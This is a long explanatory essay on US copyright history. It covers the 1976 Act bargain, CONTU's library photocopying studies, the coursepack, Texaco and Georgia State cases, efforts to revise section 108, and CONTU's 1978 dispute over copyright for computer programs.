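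According to CONTU, this section came out of a bargain. By 1967 it was clear that the revision bills did not deal directly with computers, and that a proper study would delay them. That summer Senator John McClellan met authors, publishers, educators, librarians, computer users and government agencies, then introduced a bill to create a study commission. Some users feared that the revision would restrict the computer-based information systems then coming into use, so they also asked for a three-year moratorium on liability for infringement in those systems while the commission worked. Authors and publishers rejected the idea completely and let it be known that they would try to block the entire bill if Congress attached the moratorium.

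McClellan compromised by leaving the old law unchanged. Section 117 first appeared in the January 1969 bill, along with a separate title creating the commission. The compromise gave neither immunity to users nor a new statute clearly covering computers to publishers. Both sides could probably accept this because each could keep its own reading of the old law.

The freeze would have been hard for judges to apply. The House committee explained that a court would first have to decide whether state law or the 1909 Act governed the dispute, and then work out what that law had been on 31 December 1977. The piano-roll decision was still part of the 1909 law, so Congress had rejected the readability test for every other medium but kept it for computers, along with the doubt about whether storing a text in a computer was copying.

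Section 117 had no expiry date, so the freeze could have lasted indefinitely if Congress had lost interest. The freeze ended on 12 December 1980, after just under three years, about as long as the moratorium that users originally requested. President Carter signed a replacement that day which, according to *Copyright Law and Practice*, adopted many but not all of CONTU's recommendations.

### Who took part in the bargaining

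CONTU later suggested that its creation might have made agreement on the 1976 Act possible, "at least in part". The commissioners had an interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports them. Publishers had threatened to block the bill over computers, and CONTU recorded that the tension eased once McClellan made his proposal. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Supplementary Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1975), Barbara Ringer, by then the Register, listed the seven main issues still open. Cable television was first and library photocopying second, and computer uses were not on the list. The Senate passed the bill in February 1976 by 97 votes to none.

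Even after Congress postponed the computer question, the bill had to wait years for a deal on cable television. Congress tried to write a full set of rules for cable, an industry that was changing as the parties negotiated. Litman calls the resulting provision the longest and least comprehensible in the statute, and judges that it was obsolete before it took effect. Freezing computer law for three years seems to have done less harm than this attempt at detailed rules.

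Litman mainly objects to how Congress obtained agreement on the bill. In her account, Congress in effect promised not to second-guess the substance of any bill that all the affected industries could support. Copyright owners asked for broad rights, and the users at the meetings went along as long as each got an exemption for what it already did. Those exemptions narrowed as the bargaining went on. Companies whose technologies did not yet exist could not take part in "a bargaining room filled with current stakeholders". When they arrived, their new uses would fall within the owners' rights and outside the exemptions.

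Even existing groups lost out if they stayed away from the negotiations. Veterans' and fraternal organizations mostly ignored the talks over performance rights, and after the Act took effect they found they needed licences for the music at charity events where they paid the band. They complained to Congress and got their own exemption in 1982. The piano-roll and phonograph companies had done much the same in 1906, after the Librarian of Congress left them out of the conferences that drafted the copyright bill. Future users of a machine that has not been invented cannot complain to Congress in this way.

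Jane Ginsburg, another copyright scholar, disputed this account. The rights to perform and display a work cover only public performances and displays, and fair use is a very broad limit on all the rights. Litman replied that authors' rights were still much broader than under the 1909 Act, and that the few general limits had not provided enough flexibility.

The treatment of AI training gives some support to both. According to Perlmutter, the Copyright Office found that several stages of training involve acts that fall within copyright owners' rights, and that courts will have to decide case by case whether those acts are fair use. AI developers therefore have no exemption of their own, as Litman's account would predict, but they can argue fair use, a defence that nobody had to negotiate for them in 1976.

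People at the negotiations also sometimes protected those who were absent. In 1967 educational organizations warned the Senate that the bill's broad wording might let programmers control the processes inside their programs. Arthur Miller, later a CONTU commissioner, testified for them and drafted a limit with Benjamin Kaplan, another law professor. Authors and publishers opposed it, and the Senate subcommittee wrote a narrower version, which became section 102(b). The U.S. Copyright Office explained in 1975 that Congress did not intend to protect a programmer's algorithms. The educators were thinking of their own computer use, but every later software company could use the limit too.

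Litman treats the 1980 software amendment as a notable exception to the practice of letting industries negotiate the law, because its text came from CONTU. This is probably the best argument for the freeze, which took the computer question away from parties who were negotiating their own exemptions and gave it to CONTU, which had to hear evidence and publish its reasons. The commission was still an imperfect substitute for the users missing from those negotiations, since none of its members came from a software company.

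## CONTU on photocopying, and what happened afterwards

CONTU's *Machine Reproduction* explains that the commissioners decided at their second meeting to hear no witnesses on photocopying until Congress had settled the library provisions of the 1976 Act. While they waited, they paid for research. Publishers and librarians had been arguing since the early 1960s with only sketchy figures, and a conference of both sides that began work in 1974 could not even agree on how much copying libraries did.

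### Counting the copies

CONTU and two other federal bodies hired the firm that became King Research to find out. CONTU's *Library Photocopying in the United States* summarizes the method. The researchers listed more than 21,000 libraries and sampled 360, mostly at random, though they deliberately added some of the largest. Each library reported the copies made in 1976 on machines that its staff operated or supervised. The researchers checked the results against records of 130,000 loans in a Minnesota library network, and the two agreed well.

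The survey was the best count anyone had made, though it left out coin-operated machines, school libraries, commercial copy shops, offices without a library and most copying for university classes. Libraries had produced 114 million copies, or about a billion pages, with each article or extract counted as one copy whatever its length. About 54 million of these came from copyrighted works, and 70 per cent of those came from periodicals. The copyright status of another 17 million was unknown.

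Copies from copyrighted works in 1976, in millions:

| Type of library | For its own readers | Between branches | For other libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 13.7 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 24.1 |
| Special (companies, law firms, hospitals, museums) | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 17.8 |
| Academic | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Federal | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 30.9 | 16.9 | 6.1 | 53.9 |

The copies that libraries sent each other, which had caused the biggest fight over section 108, were only about one in nine.

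CONTU's *Volume of Library Photocopying in 1976* then estimates how many copies would have needed permission if the new Act had been in force. The commission started with 3.8 million interlibrary copies of articles from American periodicals. It excluded most of these because they were too old for the guidelines to cover, replaced damaged pages, served a class, or fell within the allowance of five per journal. That left about 500,000, or 420,000 without the single-page copies. If publishers could also charge for articles more than five years old, the 500,000 would rise to 1.9 million.

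CONTU used similar subtraction and found 5.1 million chargeable copies among those made for a library's own readers and 2.3 million among those sent between branches. The total was 7.8 million, about one in seven of all copies from copyrighted works.

The commission called this figure a minimum, and it depended on some guesses about the law. The Act did not define a "library", so CONTU assumed that a city's central library and all its branches counted as one. Company libraries were a bigger uncertainty, because they could use the exemption for single copies only if they opened their collections to outsiders, and many might prefer not to. If they didn't, up to 6.4 million more copies could have needed permission, nearly doubling the total. The most important lawsuit over research copying later concerned a company library.

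### What the fees would have come to

CONTU's *Survey of Publisher Practices and Current Attitudes* found that about half of copyrighted journals expected no royalty for a copied article, and most of the others would accept fifty cents.

At fifty cents each, the 7.8 million copies would have cost libraries about $3.9 million a year, an average of roughly $180 per library. Large libraries would have paid far more, because a fifth of the libraries made almost four-fifths of the copies for local readers. For interlibrary copies alone, publishers would have collected a total of about $210,000. King Research found that nine in ten journals would have had at most fifty chargeable interlibrary copies a year nationwide. Each of those journals would have earned $25 or less, and sending the cheque might have cost more than that. These sums rest on one assumed price and a survey that missed most copying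 machines outside libraries, but they show why a precise royalty system for libraries looked like poor value. The librarians surveyed preferred a simple system even if it paid publishers less accurately.

Another study, CONTU's *Costs of Owning, Borrowing, and Disposing of Periodical Publications*, compared the cost of subscribing to a journal with the cost of borrowing it. Which is cheaper for a library depends on the subscription price, the lending fee and how often people use the journal. With a $40 subscription and an $8 lending fee, subscribing became cheaper at four or five uses a year. The researchers inferred that few libraries would want to exceed the guidelines' limit of five copies. But it was partly luck that the break-even point was so close to the limit. A journal costing $400 would have had a much higher break-even point, and the limit would still have been five.

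British evidence also suggested that library copying did little harm. Line and Wood (1975), in *The Effect of a Large-Scale Photocopying Service on Journal Sales*, examined the service run by the British Library's lending division and found little sign that it had reduced journal circulation. But Kingma and Eppard, in *Journal Price Escalation and the Market for Information*, later argued that cheap copying had led individual readers to rely on the library's subscription instead of their own, which helped push up the price that libraries paid. A survey of libraries could not have detected this, because the cancelled subscriptions belonged to individuals.

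### Almost no change

CONTU reported seven months after the 1976 Act took effect. It advised Congress to leave the new photocopying rules alone except for one amendment, which would give specific guidance on businesses that make copies on demand for profit. Leaving the rules alone was reasonable for libraries, where the commission had data and a recent agreement that nobody had yet tested. Congress did not enact the amendment, and publishers and copy shops spent much of the 1990s in court over the same question.

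The commissioners also spent a whole meeting in November 1977 discussing future technology with outside experts. They knew that publishers could already distribute text electronically and that lawyers could read court decisions in a database on a distant computer. CONTU's *Effects of Future Technological Change* said that such systems might ease the photocopying problem. An owner who kept a work in digital form and sold access by contract "may have more effective control over unauthorized use" than the publisher of a printed journal.

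If CONTU was wrong, it expected the five-yearly review to reveal the error. It wrote that if new technology required changes "five, ten, or twenty-five years hence", the review would allow Congress to consider them in time.

For the first review, CONTU's *Recommendations Concerning the Five-Year Review of Photocopying Practices* urged the Register to look at every kind of copying, including copy shops and coin-operated machines, and to start collecting data at once. It also recommended finding out whether copying fees kept journals in business and whether they affected subscriptions. CONTU arranged for a federal survey of libraries to include questions about photocopying in 1978 and 1979.

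### The Copyright Clearance Center

The Copyright Clearance Center, a clearinghouse for permissions, opened at the beginning of 1978, when the Act took effect. Publishers had set it up, with encouragement from Congress, to do roughly what Kaminstein had hoped for in 1965. A publisher registered its journal and printed a fee on the first page of each article. A company that copied the article reported the copy and paid the Center, which deducted its costs and passed the rest on to the publisher.

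This system's weakness was that somebody had to log every copy. In 1983 the Center began offering companies an annual blanket licence that covered internal copying from all registered titles for one payment. The standard terms in Copyright Clearance Center's *Annual Authorizations Service* base the fee on the number of employees, with professional staff counted separately. One price list for federal agencies set the fee at $67.60 for each legal or health employee and $29 for each administrative employee.

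The fee is also "net of" fair use. The Center says it has already allowed for copies that would have been free, so a customer cannot ask for a further discount on that ground. This spares both sides from classifying millions of copies, but a company may pay for years without learning which of its copies needed a licence.

### Two reports and a repeal

The Register's first report reached Congress in January 1983. It ran to 395 pages, or nearly 3,600 with appendices. The Copyright Office had held hearings in five cities and hired King Research again to survey more than 500 libraries and a similar number of publishers. It had also asked witnesses how libraries should treat articles more than five years old, a question the 1976 negotiators had left open.

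The Copyright Office concluded that section 108 was workable but that practice did not always match it. Library spending on acquisitions had risen faster than inflation between 1976 and 1980, and publishers had started 3.4 periodicals for every one that closed. But about a quarter of library copying transactions produced two or more copies, although section 108 allows only one. Many copies were also for people's jobs rather than private study. The Office suggested voluntary guidelines, collective licences, some changes to the statute, and studies of a surcharge on copying machines.

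Congress did not act on these suggestions. Hughes (1991), in *Elimination of the Library Photocopying Report*, told the House that neither chamber had held hearings on them. William Hughes chaired the subcommittee responsible for copyright and was introducing a bill to abolish the review. The Register's second report, in 1988, had already recommended ending the reports unless Congress changed their focus.

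By then the main library and publishing associations agreed that the law struck a fair balance. The House Judiciary Committee's *Elimination of Library Reproduction Reporting Requirement* (1991) treats this agreement as proof that the review had served its purpose. The committee expected repeal to save about $500,000, though the Congressional Budget Office estimated $150,000 over three years. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in June 1992, six months before the third report was due.

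The reviews changed so little partly because Congress could ignore them without consequence. Congress had also asked whether the section achieved the "intended" balance without saying what evidence would count, so the 1983 figures could support either answer. By 1988 the test had become whether the organized groups were content, and these were largely the same groups that had negotiated the rule.

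The disputes had also moved outside nonprofit libraries. Publishers were suing copy shops and companies, and the committee knew of only one reported case against a university. Publishers had sued New York University in 1982, and it settled by adopting a photocopying policy. A review of everything CONTU had listed might have covered those disputes more fully, but someone in Congress would still have had to act on it.

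The repeal was badly timed, because the reviews stopped just as the World Wide Web was becoming public. There would have been plenty to discuss in a 1998 report, and a 2003 report would have arrived at CONTU's twenty-five-year mark. The House Judiciary Committee had noted that the Register might need to report again on technological change, and Congress could ask for such a report at any time. Later in the 1990s, even without a review clause, the Register, Marybeth Peters, warned Congress in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* that the drafters' choice of neutral terms had worked for nearly twenty years but that change "may overtake their foresight". The repeal probably did less damage than the dates suggest, since Congress heard about the problem anyway and still left library copying largely as it was.

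### The copy shops

Courts took up commercial copying, which Congress had left alone. Kinko's, a chain of about 200 copy shops, sold "coursepacks", bound sets of readings that professors had chosen for their classes. Eight publishers sued over twelve book excerpts in packs for courses in New York. The excerpts ran from 14 to 110 pages, and Kinko's had not asked permission for any.

In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), Judge Constance Baker Motley ruled for the publishers. Kinko's argued that the packs were educational. Motley agreed that the students' use was, but held that Kinko's own use was commercial because it copied the pages to sell them. Kinko's had also added nothing to the pages. Most of the books were factual, which helped Kinko's a little, but it had copied whole chapters, and the packs competed with both book sales and the publishers' permission fees. Motley awarded $510,000 in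 damages. She declined to hold that copying for an anthology can never be fair, although the Classroom Guidelines forbid it.

James Smith, who owned Michigan Document Services in Ann Arbor, said publicly that Motley was wrong. He kept selling coursepacks without paying, and three publishers sued him over six excerpts, ranging from 5 to 30 per cent of the books. In 1996 a panel of the federal appeals court for the region ruled for Smith. The full court then reheard the case and ruled against him by eight votes to five.

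The majority and the dissenters agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about who was doing the copying. The dissenters saw the shop as a copying machine that students paid to use. They thought that if a student could lawfully copy a chapter at the library, she could pay someone else to do it. The majority answered that it was far from clear that students could copy the chapters themselves, and that a business selling the copies for profit was in a different position anyway. This seems right as a reading of the statute, which makes commercial purpose relevant, but it has the odd result that thirty students making their own copies might have a better defence than one shop doing the same work more cheaply.

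According to Selling Stock's *Photocopying Books*, more than 100 academic authors signed a statement for the defence saying that money was not their main reason for writing. Writers' groups replied that many authors whose work appeared in coursepacks wrote for a living. The majority gave the academics' statement little weight, because publishers also need a reason to invest in a book. But the majority overturned the trial judge's finding that Smith had infringed wilfully, because the law was uncertain enough for judges to disagree about it.

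### Texaco's file copies

The question of photocopying by company libraries, which CONTU had been unable to settle, reached court in 1985, when 83 publishers sued the oil company Texaco. Texaco employed several hundred research scientists, too many to examine, so the parties agreed to pick one at random. They picked Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer whose files contained complete copies of eight items from the *Journal of Catalysis*. He had made or ordered most of the copies to keep for later and had not yet used them.

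The trial judge, Pierre Leval, ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed by two votes to one in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). The majority saw the copying as a cheap way to give each scientist a personal archive. The articles were factual, which favoured Texaco, but Chickering had copied them whole.

The market factor decided the case. The publishers could not show convincingly that Texaco would otherwise have bought many more subscriptions. In the Williams & Wilkins case twenty years earlier, the same lack of evidence had helped the libraries win. But a company could now buy permission from the Copyright Clearance Center, so the appeals court counted the unpaid licence fees as harm. Leval had said that copying which might have been reasonable in 1973 was no longer reasonable once there was a convenient way to pay for it. Texaco settled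 in 1995 for more than $1 million and took out a licence from the Center.

### Is the argument circular?

Texaco's main objection was that this last step was circular. A publisher loses a licence fee only if the copier owed one, and the copier owed one only if the copying was not fair use, which was the question before the court. Counting the fee as harm therefore assumes the answer. The same reasoning would count against any use, because an owner can always set a price for it. A publisher could offer licences for quoting a sentence in a book review, for example, and then count the fees reviewers didn't pay as harm.

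Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented, added that the majority's reasoning was circular. The majority rejected the fair use defence because of the market for photocopying licences, but companies would buy those licences only if courts rejected the defence.

Chief Judge Jon Newman, writing for the majority, accepted that courts should not count every possible fee, only those from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That excludes licences for hostile reviews, which authors seldom want to sell. He also thought it sensible to treat an unpaid use as less fair when payment was easy, and more fair when there was no practical way to pay. In his view, the reasoning would become circular only if the existence of a licence settled the case by itself, and courts still had to weigh the other three fair-use factors.

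The reply is more convincing for photocopying than it might be elsewhere. The judges of 1973 had feared that a ruling for the publisher would deprive doctors of articles, and the Center removed most of the reason for that fear by letting companies pay a modest fee and carry on copying. But Newman's test is still partly circular. Publishers had built the market partly by persuading companies that they needed licences, and the more companies paid to avoid a lawsuit, the more established the market looked. The full court in the Michigan case faced the same objection and noted that the three publishers were already collecting nearly $500,000 a year in permission fees. Judge James Ryan replied in dissent that the dispute was about whether anyone owed those fees.

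As recently as 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted this objection in a suit by authors against Meta. He refused to count lost fees from licensing books for AI training as market harm.

### Georgia State

Meanwhile, universities had stopped sending students to copy shops. Georgia State University scanned excerpts and put them on a server for students to read. In 2008 Cambridge University Press, Oxford University Press and SAGE sued university officials, with financial help from the Copyright Clearance Center. Because Georgia State is a state institution, the publishers could ask for an order against future infringement but not damages.

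Judge Orinda Evans examined 48 excerpts in detail and in 2012 found that only five infringed. She used a working limit of one chapter, or 10 per cent of a book with fewer than ten chapters. The appeals court reversed in 2014. It rejected the fixed limit because judges must consider each excerpt on its own facts, and it told her to give more weight to market harm. But it also held that the university's nonprofit teaching purpose favoured fair use, even though the university had copied the text unchanged. That purpose distinguished the university from Kinko's and the Michigan shop.

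If a publisher had not offered a digital licence for a book, the appeals court inferred that the publisher did not expect to earn much from one, so free copying did little harm. The publisher's case was stronger where a licence was on sale. This approach avoids counting lost fees for licences that were never offered, but it also rewards publishers for offering licences as widely as possible.

Evans reconsidered the case in 2016 and found four infringements, but the appeals court reversed her again. In her third ruling, in 2020, she found ten. After twelve years of litigation, universities knew that most of Georgia State's excerpts had been lawful, but they still didn't know how long an excerpt they could safely scan.

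CONTU's *Economics of Property Rights as Applied to Computer Software and Data Bases* had treated free copying by favoured users as a hidden subsidy, which other buyers partly paid for, and argued that an open subsidy from taxes would be better. This description fits a university's free excerpts. But Congress never offered universities an open subsidy in place of the exemption, so in practice the choice was between the exemption and a higher bill for students or the university.

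### From shelves to contracts

By the time the Georgia State case began, many libraries no longer bought most of their journals on paper. From the mid-1990s, large publishers sold access to their journals over the internet, often in bundles covering hundreds of titles. Schonfeld, King and colleagues (2004), in *The Nonsubscription Side of Periodicals*, found that libraries generally spent less on handling an electronic title than a printed one, since they didn't have to shelve or bind electronic titles. Donald King had also led the 1976 survey.

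CONTU had predicted this arrangement. The publisher keeps the article on its server and sells access to people who accept its terms. Those terms can restrict whether a library may send an article to another library, put it in a coursepack, or keep access to it after cancelling its subscription. Section 108 does not override such terms, because one of its clauses preserves any contract that the library accepted when it obtained the work. A publisher can therefore use a contract to prohibit copying that Congress allowed, if the library has little choice but to sign.

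Companies also bought more licences, sometimes more than they could keep track of. In 2001 Information Today asked whether a company that already licensed newspaper articles through a database might pay for them again through the Copyright Clearance Center. The Center had also moved into online teaching. Its *Promotion of Distance Education Through Digital Technologies* (1999) describes a "one-stop shop" for colleges that needed permissions.

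CONTU's paragraph was a very good forecast of how publishers would regain control over libraries and companies, but it was one-sided. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and digital files are much easier to copy than paper once someone gets them out. Sci-Hub, a website Alexandra Elbakyan started in 2011, used university log-ins to download articles from publishers' servers and gave them to anyone who asked. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues estimated that by March 2017 it held more than two-thirds of all scholarly articles, and an even larger share of those behind paywalls. In 2017 a court ordered the site to pay the publisher Elsevier $15 million, but Elbakyan was outside the United States and the site stayed up.

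So copyright owners gained more control over institutions that follow the rules but lost some over everyone else. CONTU had also treated their control as a solution without asking what libraries would lose. A library that rents its journals has no copy of its own to lend or preserve unless the contract provides one.

### Attempts to rewrite section 108

In 1998, Congress fixed some of the law's problems by letting libraries make up to three preservation or replacement copies, including digital ones, though libraries could not make the digital copies available outside the building. It did not change the rules on copies for readers.

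In 2005 the Copyright Office and the Library of Congress convened the Section 108 Study Group, chaired by Laura Gasaway, a law professor and librarian, and Richard Rudick, a former publisher's lawyer. After nearly three years the members agreed that museums should qualify for the exemption, that libraries should be able to hire contractors, and that some libraries should be able to preserve published works and web pages before they disappeared. They could not agree on the issues with the most money at stake, which were the detailed rules for sending digital copies to readers and whether a licence that a library had no chance to negotiate should override the exemption.

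The Copyright Office tried again in September 2017 with a discussion document that included draft statutory language. The draft would also have added museums and replaced the three-copy limit with whatever number was reasonably necessary. Congress did not enact it.

Library associations were among those who did not want section 108 reopened, even though it had aged badly, because they had been doing better in court. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York held that fair use allowed libraries to scan millions of books to make them searchable, without relying on section 108. A new bill, which publishers would have helped negotiate, might have given libraries clearer but stricter rules. Fair use, a general defence, had become more valuable to libraries than the detailed exemption they had lobbied for in 1969.

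That strategy also has limits. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that scanned printed books and lent out the scans, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy it owned. Publishers already sold e-book licences to libraries, and the judges held that the free scans would compete with them. This was a stronger case of market harm than Texaco's, because the scans replaced a product that libraries were buying.

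Congress has apparently not taken up the 2017 draft, and in December 2026 the working rules of section 108 are still mostly those of 1976. A librarian who receives a request for an article from another library's printed journal still counts the year's copies to stay within the limit of five. If the article comes from an electronic journal, she has to check the licence.

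## CONTU's argument over software, 1975 to 1978

The software chapter is the only part of CONTU's final report with dissents. Every commissioner agreed that the law should protect programs somehow, but they disagreed about whether copyright was the right way, and especially about whether it should cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

The Copyright Office had been registering programs since 1964, though it was unsure whether it should. Its announcement, reprinted in Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), called two questions doubtful: whether a program was the "writing of an author", and whether a tape that only a machine could read was a "copy". *Baker v. Selden* and the piano-roll case had raised those doubts. The Office gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, prompted by John Banzhaf, a Columbia law student who had submitted a program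 already printed in a student newspaper. But registration did not settle whether a court would enforce the copyright.

In 1970 Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, doubted that copyright for programs made economic sense. Samuelson (2011) concluded in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited* that Breyer's scepticism was warranted at the time. Samuelson (2012) points out that Arthur Miller, who chaired CONTU's software subcommittee, would have known Breyer's argument. The commission heard from the computer industry's associations in May 1976 and circulated a draft in 1977. A majority adopted the subcommittee's report in April 1978, according to Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* (2017).

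### The majority's case

The majority began with the cost of copying. Early computers ran programs wired into boards, and a second board cost about as much to make as the first. CONTU's *Computer Programs* compares the board to the ridged brass wheel in a music box, which hardly needed legal protection. By the 1970s programs came on magnetic tape, which was cheap to duplicate. Computers had also become general-purpose machines, so a small firm that made no hardware could write one program and sell it to many customers.

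The majority saw four ways for such a firm to cover its costs. It could charge the first buyer for everything, spread the cost over many copies with some protection against copying, find a sponsor, or give the program away. Charging the first buyer for everything would make most programs too expensive, and sponsorship and giveaways were rare outside universities and government research. The remaining option was to sell many copies, which was practical only if customers and rivals could not freely duplicate them.

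This is a good argument for some kind of protection, but to justify copyright, the majority had to show that the alternatives were worse. CONTU's *Copyright and Other Methods Compared* notes that the Supreme Court had rejected program patents in all three cases it had considered. Even if patents became available, few programs would be novel enough to qualify, and each patent would block people who had invented the same method independently. Trade secret law protects business information only while it stays confidential, so it worked for a custom program that a large customer used under contract, but not for one sold to the public in shops.

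The New York University economists whom CONTU had paid to study the question also preferred copyright to secrecy, because secrecy led firms to waste effort writing what others had already written. But they estimated that the best term of protection was between two and fourteen years, because they wanted programs to become free while people still had a use for them. Their range was wide because they had to guess at their inputs, but a program written by a company's employees would get seventy-five years, more than five times the top of the range. The majority had said that copyright should give nobody more economic power than was needed to encourage people to create, yet they did not recommend a shorter term.

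The second premise was that a program is a set of instructions, and therefore a writing. A clerk could read a payroll program and work out everyone's wages by hand, so on this view the program was still a text even though a machine usually followed it. The majority cited a ruling in which Judge Learned Hand accepted copyright in a list of invented words for coded telegrams, and they thought programs communicated with people far better than such a list did. They counted flow charts, source code and object code as works of authorship.

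The third premise dealt with the fear of monopoly. CONTU's *Scope of Copyright in Programs* explains that copyright stops people from taking a program's text but leaves them free to make a computer carry out the same process, unless someone has patented it. But a program of a few obvious steps would get no copyright, just as a court had refused to protect the instruction "apply hook to wall". Programmers could also copy particular instructions from another program if those were the only way to do a job. The majority took that rule from a 1958 case about an insurance company that had copied the wording of a lawyer's forms to use his idea.

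Finally, the majority thought judges could decide where the text of a program ended and the process began. Everyone accepted the argument from cost, so the commissioners argued about the other three premises, often by analogy.

### The record, the game and *Hamlet*

The majority's favourite comparison was with recorded music. Songs and programs were stored on the same kind of tape. In both cases, a machine moved the tape past a magnetic head, producing small currents that led to physical work. The majority reasoned that a program was no more a part of the computer than a tape of a song was a part of the tape player.

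Hersey, in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, replied that a record gives the listener what the musicians put into it, but the user of a program never hears or sees what the programmer wrote, because the writing "is spent in the labor of the machine." He thought a program was more like the magnetic card that opens a lock or works a cash machine. Nobody thinks the card is literature, though it also passes over a magnetic head and causes something to happen.

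Hersey's argument is stronger. The comparison with tape shows only that a work can be copyrighted even if it is invisible to the naked eye, which Congress had already decided in 1976. A tape can store almost anything, so being stored on one doesn't make something a work of authorship.

The comparison with games supports the majority's case better. The creator of a new board game can use copyright to stop a rival from reprinting the rule booklet, but not to stop anyone from playing the game. The majority argued that copyright in a program would work the same way.

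This states the principle fairly, but a player can read the rules, remember them and put the booklet away. A computer needs the program inside it every time, so nobody can run the program without making a copy. The majority therefore recommended that lawful users be allowed to load a program without infringing. A rival also has to write a complete new set of rules that produces the same game, and its success depends on finding out how the original works. The majority said that programmers were free to read copyrighted programs and reuse the ideas in them. But they also said that copyright would leave trade secrecy intact, so a company could sell object code without ever showing anyone the source, and its rivals might struggle to discover the ideas they had the right to use.

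In November 1976, Miller asked Daniel McCracken, vice-president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, how much freedom a rival would have in writing his own version of a program. McCracken said that the number of ways to write a program was infinite in principle and "in practice dozens, hundreds." Miller asked whether this was comparable to the theoretically infinite number of ways of writing *Hamlet*, and McCracken said he believed so. McCracken answered "Perhaps" when Miller asked whether some ways of writing a program would make the machine run more efficiently than others.

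Dozens of alternatives are far fewer than infinitely many, and that "perhaps" left the main difficulty unaddressed. A programmer whose work must fit into a small memory and finish the payroll on time has fewer choices than a playwright. Counting alternatives is also a poor test, because engineers can design a bridge in any number of ways and this doesn't make the bridge a literary work.

McCracken's evidence is more useful on the narrower question of whether protecting one program leaves room for competing ones. He told Miller that hundreds of different compilers (programs that translate source code into object code) existed for the programming language FORTRAN. If so many people had solved the same problem separately, copyright in one solution was unlikely to stop the next person from writing another.

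### The cam and the drill

Hersey's own analogy was a cam, a shaped piece of metal that pushes another part back and forth as it turns. He described one that makes a drill advance quickly while the hole is shallow, pull back to clear the chips, go in more slowly as the hole deepens, stop at an exact depth, and then withdraw and wait for the next piece of metal. Someone first wrote these steps down, and a computer program could contain the same instructions. Yet nobody would call the finished cam a literary work.

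This is a strong reply to the majority's second premise. If a cam embodies a set of instructions and is still only a machine part, embodying instructions cannot be enough to make something a writing. The analogy is weaker on the cost of copying, because anyone who wants a second cam has to machine it. Hersey's cam closely resembles the ridged wheel in the majority's music box, but the majority used the wheel to discuss the price of duplication, while Hersey was interested in what the cam did.

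The majority also replied that marks on a tape correspond one to one with printed characters, so a tape can always produce a readable listing, which a cam cannot do. This is true of a tape of source code. But a printout of object code is mostly numbers. A skilled programmer can decipher them with effort, but they usually lack the names and explanatory notes in the original. Hersey compared reading object code to a repairman "reading" the circuits of a television set.

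He also argued more generally that printed instructions tell a person how to do a job, while a program in a running computer "does the work." He noticed that even the commission, in its chapter on computer-made works, wrote that programs select, arrange, simulate and play, and never that they describe these actions.

The majority replied that copyright had never depended on what people did with a work. Their example was a printed table of sines, which is copyrightable even though everyone who looks up fifty degrees gets the same number. Melville Nimmer, the commission's vice-chairman, had a better answer. He pointed out that a record makes a record player produce a Cole Porter melody, rather than telling it how to make one, so making a machine do work cannot by itself disqualify something from copyright. Nimmer accepted Hersey's other point, that most programs, unlike records, do not end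 in anything like music for someone to hear.

The most awkward testimony for the majority came from J.C.R. Licklider, an MIT professor who had earlier run the Pentagon office that funded research on interactive computing. In November 1977 he described how programmers might translate a long program into a higher-level language and then back into a lower-level one. He said that only the "essential underlying idea" survived each translation, and that programmers "don't care a thing for the particulars of the expression." Hersey concluded that if copyright followed a program through such adaptations, it would protect the idea, which copyright is not supposed to do.

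Licklider was exaggerating, since anyone who has to repair another person's program cares how it is written. His point also doesn't excuse someone who duplicates a tape, because that person takes the whole text whether he cares about it or not. But if a program's value is in what it does, courts face an unattractive choice. They can limit copyright to the wording, which stops little besides duplication because a competitor can rewrite the program, or they can extend it to rewritten versions, which begins to protect the method. The majority expected most infringers in the near future to be plain copyists, and those cases rarely require courts to choose.

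### Did anyone need it?

Hersey argued that the industry was managing well without copyright. From 1964 to the start of 1977, the Copyright Office registered only 1,205 programs, and IBM and Burroughs accounted for 971 of them. A newsletter publisher estimated that American programmers were writing about a million programs a year, counting major adaptations. Hersey thought even the few registrations were mostly precautions by large manufacturers.

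These figures only partly measure demand for copyright. The Office registered only published programs, and according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, it required a full text that the public could inspect. Companies that relied on secrecy therefore had good reason not to register. Under the 1909 Act, a publisher obtained copyright by publishing with a notice and did not have to register until it wanted to sue. Many of those million programs must also have been written for the programmer's own employer, which had no plans to sell them.

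So the count shows that companies preferred secrecy under the old law. The 1976 Act protected unpublished works automatically, which let companies have both copyright and secrecy. This weakens Hersey's evidence that nobody wanted copyright, but supports his prediction that copyright would not persuade companies to disclose their programs.

CONTU also paid Harbridge House, a consulting firm, to survey the industry. Richard Miller, a vice-president of the firm, worked with Brown and other colleagues to send questionnaires to more than 300 members of the Association of Data Processing Service Organizations (ADAPSO), and they reported the results in *Legal Protection of Computer Software, An Industrial Survey*. More than 100 companies replied, and ten others answered a shorter version printed in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*. The typical respondent was less than ten years old, had fewer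 than 100 employees and sold under $5 million of products and services a year.

Few of them were worried:

- 4 per cent had abandoned a program for lack of protection;
- 15 per cent, mostly larger companies, said they might change their marketing if protection improved;
- 76 per cent said the 1976 Act would make no difference to how they marketed programs;
- 1 per cent called for further legal protection.

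Harbridge House concluded that copyright was "of monumental insignificance to the industry", a phrase that Hersey quoted to Congress.

The sample can't quite support that phrase. About two-thirds of the companies did not reply, and many respondents skipped the question about which form of protection they preferred. Respondents commonly worked in consulting, contract programming or running data centres, where a contract already governs what the customer may do. The survey also could not reach people who never started a firm because they feared copying. The respondents thought that general business programs needed some protection and that scientific and systems programs did not. Their answers are fairly good evidence about the software industry of 1977, but poor evidence about the over-the-counter trade that the majority had in mind.

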